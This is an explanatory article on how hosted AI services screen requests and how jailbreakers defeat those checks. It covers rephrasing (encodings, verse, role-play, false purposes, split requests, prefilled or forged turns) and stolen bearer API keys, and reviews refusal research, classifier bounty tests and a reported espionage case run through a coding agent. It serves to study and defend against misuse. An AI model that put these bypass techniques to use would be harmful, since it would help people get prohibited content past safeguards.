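# Bypassing AI model guardrails through prompt rephrasing and stolen API tokens

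## How a hosted model decides whom to serve and what to refuse

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers and answers requests sent over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell access this way. Customers never hold a copy of the model, so every request and answer passes through the provider's systems, where the provider can inspect it, block it or close the account behind it. Providers use this control to charge for access and to keep their models from helping with, for example, biological weapons or attacks on computer systems.

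People who want prohibited content from a hosted model commonly either reword the request or send it through someone else's account. Rewording means changing the request's language or framing, or splitting it into parts, while keeping its aim. Using someone else's account usually involves a stolen API key, a secret string that lets a program use a model on the account's behalf. A service can block one method and still be vulnerable to the other, because rewording targets its checks on content and a stolen key targets its check on identity.

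A guardrail is any measure that stops a model from producing prohibited content, whether trained into the model or placed around it. A refusal is when the model itself declines a request, as it was trained to do. A classifier is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and decides whether to block it. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets a prohibited answer despite the guardrails, though usage of the term varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's flagship models, describes jailbreak tests run without the classifiers that surround the model in production. A prompt can therefore count as a jailbreak in those tests even if the complete service would block the request or the answer.

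### The path of one request

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant on a hosted model. When a shopper types a question, the shop's server adds its own instructions and API key, then sends everything to the provider. The stages below are in roughly the order they happen, though the details vary by provider and some stages run at the same time.

| Stage | What it has to work with | What it can do |
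|---|---|---|
| Credential check | A secret string | Admit or reject the request, and fix which account pays |
| Account settings | The account's approvals, limits and risk rating | Decide which model answers and how strictly |
| Input classifier | The text of the request, often with the earlier conversation | Block it, pass it to a closer check, or add cautionary instructions |
| The model | The shop's instructions, the conversation and the request | Answer, answer in part, or refuse |
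| Output classifier | The answer so far, sometimes with the request beside it | Pause or stop the answer |
| Logging and abuse monitoring | Stored requests, answers and warnings from many sessions | Warn, restrict or suspend the account |

### The key and the bill

The credential check is the simplest stage. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, a program sends its key as a "bearer" credential in a header of each request, and the usage counts against an organisation and project. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such credentials, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in every way that any other possessor can, without proving anything further. A copied key therefore works as well as the original, and the provider's server cannot tell the two apart from the key alone.

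Services accept a key alone because an unattended program can't confirm a code on a phone, as a person logging in can. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the usual solution, in which a user logs in once, with whatever checks the service demands, and then generates keys that programs can use without an interactive login. A second check such as the phone code therefore protects the creation of the key but not its later use. OpenAI also accepts access tokens that expire after a short time. These are bearer credentials too, so a thief can use one until it expires.

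The word "token" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Many reports call an API key an API token, and Unit 42 calls the theft of keys "token jacking". A text token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read text and providers charge for it. A thief who steals one API key can run up a bill for billions of text tokens.

Providers charge by text tokens because they can't know in advance how much work a customer will request. A conversation may end after one line, while an automated job may feed its own output back to the model for hours. A hard stop would break the customer's product, so many providers, as Unit 42 explains, set no limit on an account's usage. They bill for usage periodically, so if someone steals an API token, the account's owner may not notice until the invoice arrives.

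Paying in advance offers only limited protection against a stolen key. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one interface, warns that anyone who obtains a leaked key with no credit limit can spend the entire balance, including automatic top-ups.

### The account's settings

After the service identifies the account from the key, it looks up what that account may do. The account can also affect what the model refuses, because providers no longer apply the same refusal standard to everyone. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable boundary, so that for accounts the company rates as higher risk, the model refuses many requests about computer attacks that it would answer for an ordinary customer.

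OpenAI also relaxes some safeguards for approved security teams through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which gives them more help with work that has both defensive and offensive uses. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates that a software flaw is real), Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Approval does not lift every restriction. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with approval.

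Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, this approval applies to a specific organisation, project, model and product, so entering a restricted model's name is not enough to reach it. For its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires customers to list permitted network addresses before they send any requests. The address provides evidence of where a request comes from, which a bearer key alone does not.

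### Checks on the text

Next, classifiers screen the request. Providers tend to do this in two steps because running a large, careful model on every message would be slow and expensive. At OpenAI, a fast classifier checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two fields where the company applies its strictest safeguards. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of threat, if any, the generated response falls into, and blocks high-risk responses. This design has an obvious weakness, because the slower model never examines a message that the fast one has passed.

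A classifier can also trigger a milder response than blocking. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can steer the answer by adding instructions to the text that Claude, Anthropic's model, receives.

The model then receives the standing instructions, the conversation and the new request together, and either answers or declines. Developers train it to decline using examples, and this behaviour has to generalize to requests the examples don't cover. Rewording exploits the cases where it doesn't. For biological topics, OpenAI trains this behaviour separately from its classifiers, hoping that each will catch requests the other misses.

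Most services stream an answer, which means they send it piece by piece as the model writes it. If the output classifier detects something harmful halfway through, it can stop the rest, but the user already has the first half. OpenAI partly addresses this by monitoring the model's internal activations, the numerical signals inside the network, while the model writes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the stream while a separate check examines the text. For users who may be breaking the rules, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a stricter form, in which the service withholds the whole answer until the check has finished and shows nothing if the answer fails.

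How much of the conversation the classifier sees also matters. Anthropic's earlier system judged requests and answers separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an answer could look harmless by itself but prove harmful when read with the question. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange.

Anyone who tests a service should know that the labels on these events can mislead. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three outcomes that a developer might loosely call a refusal:

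- When a classifier steps in during streaming, the API returns a technically successful response that carries the label "refusal".
- When the model itself declines, the API returns ordinary text without any label.
- When the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code.

A team can't measure how often the service turns down requests by counting only errors or only "refusal" labels. The error count misses the first two, and the label count misses every case in which the model itself declined.

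### Records over time

All the checks so far cover one exchange or, at most, one conversation. Abuse monitoring looks for misuse in an account's pattern of requests over time. Providers need it because a harmful project may not contain a harmful message. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and products. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* instead describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through. A classifier that evaluates each variation separately has no record of the other attempts.

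Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, scores accounts on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether repetition suggests intent. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. Microsoft then reviews the account automatically, with human review in some unclear cases, and emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends access. OpenAI's process for its GPT-5 and later models is similar. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold gets errors and a warning, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. A classifier acts within seconds, but account review can take a week, by which time a thief with a stolen key may well have finished.

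Monitoring of this kind needs stored text, but many business customers have contracts under which the provider stores none. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reports that the existing safety systems evaluate each of these customers' interactions individually, and previews a new system to close that gap. Anthropic instead began to require 30 days' storage for its most capable models in June 2026. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* has since announced an alternative in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse them, and any warnings go directly to the customer's staff. This seems reasonable for a bank with a security department, but it would probably achieve little at a firm where nobody reads the warnings.

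### Chat products and direct access

A person who uses ChatGPT or Claude in a browser logs in to an account with the provider. The provider writes the system instructions, which set out the model's role and limits before the conversation begins. It also chooses the filters and keeps the records.

With direct access through an API (application programming interface, the channel programs use), the customer controls much of this. The provider's training and the classifiers it runs for everyone still apply. But the shop in the example writes its own system instructions, well or badly, and may control some of the filters. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* lists several settings, including the default, which blocks content of medium or high severity in four categories of harm. Eligible customers can also apply to turn off Microsoft's human review of their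 traffic, though Microsoft says this may make detection less accurate.

Other protections exist only if the customer builds them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers make users register and log in, limit the length of what users can type, and run text through OpenAI's free moderation service. It also recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, a scrambled but stable code for each end user, to every request, though OpenAI says the identifier is optional.

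The identifier matters because every shopper's question reaches the provider under the same key. The shop may know which shopper is typing, but the provider can otherwise identify only the shop. If one shopper spends an evening trying jailbreaks, the provider's records attribute the attempts to the shop, and without identifiers OpenAI may temporarily revoke the entire organisation's access. With identifiers, it can block just that user. A blocked user can still open a new account with the shop, and only the shop can prevent that.

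### The person and the purpose

Content checks examine the text of a request, and the credential check examines a secret string. Neither directly shows who sent the request or what that person means to do with the answer. A security engineer and an intruder can ask for the same exploit in the same words, and the sender can invent any stated purpose. Approval programmes such as Daybreak Blue vet people beforehand to supply this information, but afterwards the service recognises an approved customer largely by its credentials.

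OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. That is correct as a statement of policy, but the guardrails that enforce the policy have little besides the wording to rely on. Anthropic reports that thieves have also stolen enterprise customers' credentials and misused them in ways that are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anyone who reviews a service built on a hosted model therefore has to determine separately whether the service will refuse a prohibited request however someone words it, and whether the sender is the account's owner.

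## Why rewording can get a refused request answered

A model that refuses a request may answer it when it is reworded. For example, a library might run an assistant on a hosted model and instruct it not to reveal how a certain detective novel ends. If a reader asks who the murderer is, the assistant declines. The same reader may get the name by asking for a limerick about the last chapter, by claiming to be a teacher writing an exam on the book, or by asking a dozen small questions about who is where on the final page.

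The library's rule is in the model's instructions, whereas a refusal to help with weapons comes mainly from the model's training. In both cases, the model may fail to recognize that a prohibition covers a request that is worded differently.

### Learning to refuse from examples

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a large collection of writing. Pretraining alone produces little tendency to refuse requests, so developers add that afterwards, typically in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good responses, which are refusals when the request is prohibited. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely.

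Both steps teach the model to refuse through examples rather than an explicit rule, so the model has to generalise from them. The examples cover far fewer kinds of text than pretraining, which includes many languages, verse, computer code, exam papers and old ciphers. A model can therefore understand a request written in a form that none of its refusal examples used.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

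*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of failure: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much of the later work starts from this explanation. The models tested, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, have long been superseded.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree. A jailbreak can make them conflict by surrounding a prohibited request with instructions that are harmless in themselves but leave no natural room for a refusal. For example, a reader might ask the library assistant to reply only as a game-show host announcing tonight's winner. Training has rewarded the model for following harmless instructions like this, and once an answer has begun in the host's voice, pretraining favours continuing over switching abruptly to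 a refusal.

Wei and colleagues checked that the instructions themselves were responsible. One set of style constraints got GPT-4 to give prohibited answers to 25% of their test requests. When they inverted the constraints to encourage a typical refusal, the figure fell to zero.

They also argued that making models larger would not remove the conflict. In the kind of reinforcement learning behind GPT-4, the training score rewards good answers but subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its pretrained version. The penalty keeps the model fluent, but it also means that training balances safety against behavior learned in pretraining from the start.

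Mismatched generalisation means that a model can process kinds of text that its safety training didn't cover. The clearest evidence came from requests written in a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't decode these requests, so it gave almost no harmful answers to them. GPT-4 could decode them and answered about a third of the prohibited ones, so its greater ability made it more vulnerable to this method. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter can't flag text it can't decode. This is a problem for any service that puts a small, fast classifier in front of a large model.

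Training against one known form of attack did not solve the problem either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play variant in the tests, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other kinds of rewording still worked on it. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, an example of over-refusal.

Later work mostly accepts the same two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them based on which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation from tests that combine several techniques.

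In the February 2026 system card for its commercial model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model reliably refused direct requests for the synthesis of controlled drugs but occasionally answered functionally identical ones in a different technical form. The model was also less resistant to misuse in a small pilot in which it operated a computer through windows and menus. Anthropic thinks its standard training is probably less effective in that setting, which is an example of mismatched generalisation. The model also complied with harmful requests more often when its extended reasoning was switched off or its effort was set to low, which is a risk for developers who use these settings to save computing.

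One incident in the card fits the 2023 account less well. The model's reasoning correctly identified the drug that a disguised request would produce, but its answer still gave detailed guidance. The failure came after the model had recognised the drug, and research on what happens inside models covers this kind of failure in some detail.

### The first words of the answer

A model writes one text token at a time and chooses each based on everything before it, including its own words, so the opening of an answer constrains the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal relies heavily on this. They call it shallow safety alignment when safety training has changed a model's behaviour mainly over the first few text tokens of its output.

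Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and 96% of its answers began with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then forced the base version, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with such a phrase. Its rate of harmful answers dropped from 69% to 2% with the most effective phrase, and the rate for Google's Gemma dropped from 85% to 1%. A model without safety training can appear safe when its answers start like refusals, because in ordinary writing people seldom refuse a request and then fulfill it.

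The group next measured where the trained model and its base version differ. For a request $x$ and the beginning of a harmful answer $y_{<k}$, they computed

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where each $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next text token and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when both models would continue identically. $D_k$ was large for the first few positions and much smaller after that. So if an answer somehow gets past its opening without a refusal, the safety-trained model continues much as the untrained one would. When the researchers supplied progressively more of a harmful answer's opening themselves, the rate of harmful completions climbed from near zero to more than half.

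The training methods explain why. People who write example responses don't write ones that start to comply and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for finishing one. Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and training on them often made the model more robust.

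*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the alignment of current models as shallow and bases a defence on that property. The defence replaces the stock refusal phrase at the start of the output with an explicit assessment and decision.

However, refusal may depend on slightly more than the first few words of an answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) supplied an agreeable phrase to begin the answers of small open models. This cut refusals of harmful requests to 5% or less in four models, although the models' internal signals still marked the requests as harmful. Kwon then strengthened this harm signal over different parts of a window containing the supplied phrase and the next 18 text tokens. Strengthening it over the first half of the window restored refusal in 42% of cases, as many as strengthening it over the whole window. Strengthening it over only the second half restored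 refusal in 6% of cases, and at only the first position in 9%.

Kwon also tested why the supplied phrase works. Blocking the model's attention to the phrase eliminated much of the harmful continuation, and the same thing happened in a base model with no safety training. The phrase seems to work mainly because models tend to continue a text the way it began.

One defence is therefore to stop callers from writing the start of the model's answer. Programs that called Claude could once do this through a feature called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for legitimate purposes, such as making the model produce a particular data format or stay in character. Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that attackers could exploit the same feature. Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not support prefilling, according to Anthropic's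 *Claude Platform release notes*. A caller can still ask for an answer that opens in a certain way, but the model writes the opening itself and can refuse.

Removing the option to insert text is more dependable than expecting a model to notice the insertion. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.5, when prompted to look, detected inserted text that opposed its own preferences in only 9–35% of cases.

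The change doesn't stop callers from forging complete earlier turns and attributing them to the model. Anthropic still tests Opus 4.6 against conversations containing such turns, and found it only slightly less vulnerable to them than its predecessor. A service can protect itself against forgery by its own users by keeping the conversation history on its server and never accepting past turns from the user's browser.

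### Recognising harm and refusing it

While a model processes text, each text token has an associated list of numbers, its activation, which the model updates layer by layer. Researchers can look for a concept in these numbers by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of requests and subtracting:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result $r$ is a direction in the space of possible activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single such direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model stop refusing harmful ones while keeping its general abilities. A customer of a hosted model can't edit its activations directly but can change them by rewording the prompt, and some jailbreaks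 weaken the refusal signal this way.

Other researchers have since found several directions that can each influence refusal, so the single-direction account was too simple. They also found a separate direction for harmfulness. The harmfulness signal can be read at the end of the user's request, and the refusal signal just after it, where the model is about to answer. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

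*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how different kinds of successful jailbreak affect the model's harm and refusal signals. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. These two patterns look a lot like the internal effects of competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, respectively, though this is an interpretation that the experiment did not set out to test. Rewriting the request in more persuasive language does not fit either cause neatly, because it suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied.

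The harm signal then came back, but only after the model had started its answer. It was strong for personas and persuasive rewriting and weaker for the code disguise. This gives some support to monitoring a model's activations as it writes, because a request that looked harmless at first may no longer look so partway through the answer.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked more closely at role-play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and took the difference in activations between the two, first for the plain requests ($r$) and then for the same requests inside a role-play ($\delta$). The score

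$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

is about one if role-play leaves the distinction between harmful and harmless at full strength, and about zero if it wipes it out. Where role-play had overturned a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75–0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09–0.14 at the point where the answer begins. Where the model had held out and refused, the second figure was 0.26–0.30. The information was present at the request and had faded by the place where it needed to affect the answer.

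Reversing the internal changes restored refusal, so the weakened signal was at least part of the cause. However, one adjustment of this type also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in a Llama model and by 87 in a Gemma model.

Averages can hide how much individual jailbreaks differ. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) took successful jailbreaks one at a time, from a collection covering 35 methods, and searched for the smallest set of changes inside the model that would bring back the refusal. In a Llama model, this took an average of about six changes, each to one concept at one token. Earlier techniques, which rank their changes once and average over the whole request, routinely failed even with 20 changes.

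In one case that Kumar and Ahuja examined in detail, the jailbreak weakened a signal for harmful requests and strengthened one that normally accompanies harmless programming questions. Other jailbreaks may well depend on other signals, so a fix built around one successful prompt may not stop the next. The method counts a refusal as restored when the first text token of the answer matches that of the original refusal, which is a convenient but imperfect measure.

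Several groups have turned such findings into defences:

- Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both at the request and during the answer. This cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 in each of their two main test models, without more over-refusal.
- *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains several refusal directions as backups for one another. Jailbreaks weakened the individual directions by 10–58% but failed to suppress all of them at once.
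- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the fact that evidence of harm builds up as an answer proceeds. It inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn partway through the answer and reads the signal there, where it is much clearer than in the surrounding words.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of a hosted model. The drug incident in Anthropic's system card suggests that large commercial models can also recognize a harmful request without refusing it, but it is much harder to judge from outside how often this happens.

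### Changing the form

The simplest kind of rewording keeps the question but changes its form. A reader of the detective novel might ask in Portuguese, put the question in the past tense, or request the solution in rhyme. A capable model can still interpret the question, but the text resembles fewer of the examples used to train the model to refuse. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each gave prohibited answers to 12% of requests when a variant based on verse was used. With a variant based on encoding, the rates were 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude v1.3, compared with 3% or less for the plain requests.

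The model's own refusal and an input classifier trained mostly on ordinary prose are the stages most likely to miss such a change. An output classifier has a better chance of catching it. If the reader asks in Portuguese and the assistant names the murderer in plain English, the output classifier can detect the name. It loses this advantage when the answer is disguised too, unless it can decode every form the model can write in.

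### Changing the purpose or the role

A reader can also ask the question openly but give a different reason for asking, like the supposed teacher with an exam to write. Another reader might ask the assistant to play the detective and explain the case to the assembled suspects. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play and professional scenarios cut average refusal rates in four open models from 41–99% to 0–10%. For three of the models, the researchers also removed a short standing instruction, so the framing may not account for the whole drop.

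When a user gives a false purpose for a prohibited request, the model's refusal is the weak safeguard, because developers want models to consider context and the purpose would often make the request legitimate if it were true. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 would often write hateful posts when told they were for training a hate-speech filter. An input classifier may do better than the model, since the prohibited request is still visible and the classifier can judge it without regard to the stated purpose.

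Some people who say they are building such filters, or that they are teachers, are telling the truth. A service that ignored every stated purpose would turn them away along with the impostors. The service can tell honest users from impostors only with evidence from outside the conversation, such as prior approval by the provider.

### Dividing the request

The third reader asks whether the butler is still employed in the last chapter, then which characters attend the wedding, who inherits the house, and why the inspector needs a second car. She never asks who the murderer is. Each question is reasonable by itself, and a library assistant should answer questions about characters and plot. After enough answers, she knows who the murderer is even though the assistant never gave the name.

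Splitting a request across several messages is the hardest kind of rewording to stop, because each message can be unobjectionable on its own. A better classifier can learn to recognize a disguised request, which still contains the prohibited question, but a split request may not contain that question anywhere. The user plans the split and combines the answers outside the service. The input classifier, the model and the output classifier can therefore each make a defensible decision about every message, and the user can still get the prohibited answer.

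A classifier that reads the entire conversation can sometimes detect what the questions are leading to. The reader can then spread them over several sessions, so that only abuse monitoring can connect them, or over several providers, so that no provider has all of them. Stricter rules for each message don't help much, because to block every combination the library would have to forbid nearly all discussion of the plot, and readers would have little reason to use the assistant.

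Published measurements rarely separate the effect of splitting a request into parts from that of other multi-message tactics. The closest figure is from the testing company Promptfoo, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Some of that rise probably reflects persistence, since a user who can keep trying needs only one attempt to work.

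In an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators divided their work into small technical tasks. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The operators claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and to be testing defences, and the tasks they gave the model looked routine without the rest of the plan. Security staff do many of the same tasks every day, so a rule against the individual steps would have blocked their work too. Anthropic caught the group because its activity went on long enough to stand out, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded by then.

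## How well current guardrails hold and what they cost

Experts now need hours to jailbreak the best-protected hosted models, while earlier models took them minutes. Most of that gain comes from classifiers around the model, and it covers only a few subjects, mainly biological and chemical weapons. The classifiers use computing power and block some legitimate questions.

### Training a classifier from written rules

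Anthropic published detailed tests of its own classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The goal was to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of prohibited questions in a field. The researchers reasoned that a trick that works on one question is of little use to a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon, because the novice needs correct help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

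Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the content to block includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the content to allow includes high-school chemistry and common medications. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites them as known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new jailbreaks, including long conversations. This addresses the main weakness of refusal training, which is that its examples cover too few forms of text. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate more examples.

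The 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. After each text token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

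where $y$ is 1 if the whole answer of $T$ text tokens is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p$ is the classifier's estimate after the first $k$ of them. The sum penalises wrong estimates at every position (BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for wrong probabilities), which pushes the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early. The first term keeps it in practice at ordinary text prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

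### Thousands of hours of attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through the bug bounty company HackerOne. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten prohibited questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. The attackers got some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with similar detail.

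One report at first looked like a complete success. The output classifier had flagged the answer, but an error in the surrounding software still let through up to 128 text tokens afterward.

The prototype refused legitimate requests much more often than later versions did. Anthropic then trained improved classifiers on a smaller model, aimed at chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on jailbreaks held out from training. The model alone refused 14% of these jailbreaks, and the system with classifiers refused more than 95%. The classifiers raised refusals on the company's Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to answer a request by 23.7%. These figures are for the improved version, while the thousands of hours of testing were on the prototype, so they are not results for a single system.

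### The 2026 successor

Attackers later found 13 high-risk jailbreaks against the older two-classifier design, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attackers scattered the request through harmless text, while others had the model disguise its answer.

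Disguising a prompt makes the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's first remedy, the single classifier for the whole exchange, roughly halved the rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed about a tenth of traffic to the expensive one. It then replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a very simple calculation on the activations that the guarded model produces anyway. At each text token $t$ the probe computes

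$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ collects the activations from all the model's layers, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per text token, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training a probe to judge an answer in progress is awkward, because the training label describes the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to call those sentences 50% likely to be harmful. Anthropic made two changes. It averaged the probe's raw score over 16 text tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm, and it weighted the training penalty at each position by

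$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Innocent openings score low and so count for almost nothing, which leaves the probe free to call them harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, since a single alarm can cut off the answer.

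In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. A weighted average of the two scores then decides. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues compared four stages of the design:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production requests refused |
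|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the older design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as it did in the 2025 tests, the new one would add less than 1%.

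The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours and did not produce sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and there would be about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that outside experts, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although none had been found during the bounty programme.

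Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate of 2025. But a later version of Anthropic's older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement can't be due to the new architecture.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence on a fixed collection of jailbreaks overstates how well it works, because real attackers change tactics when an attempt fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

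Defenders can partly answer with Anthropic's bounty tests, in which participants could adapt their attacks freely and were paid for succeeding. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that any one classifier is sound. They compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because an attacker has to find holes that line up. On this view, a defense should be measured by how much work it takes to jailbreak, and a system that takes an expert 30 hours to break will stop most people who would like to misuse it.

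This is good evidence that guardrails have value, but it is weaker than it seems because only the person who finds the jailbreak has to spend the 30 hours. A universal jailbreak is reusable by definition, so the next person may need only a copy. Protection then depends on how soon the provider learns of the jailbreak and closes it.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how much expert effort it takes to jailbreak several companies' models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart.

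According to the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers went from needing minutes to find a universal jailbreak to needing several hours. The government also reports that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied between companies.

A more capable model does not automatically have this protection. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team (the staff who play the attacker) attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to the models' capability. The protection also covers only the kinds of misuse the developer chose to guard against. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only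 about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other kinds of harmful request.

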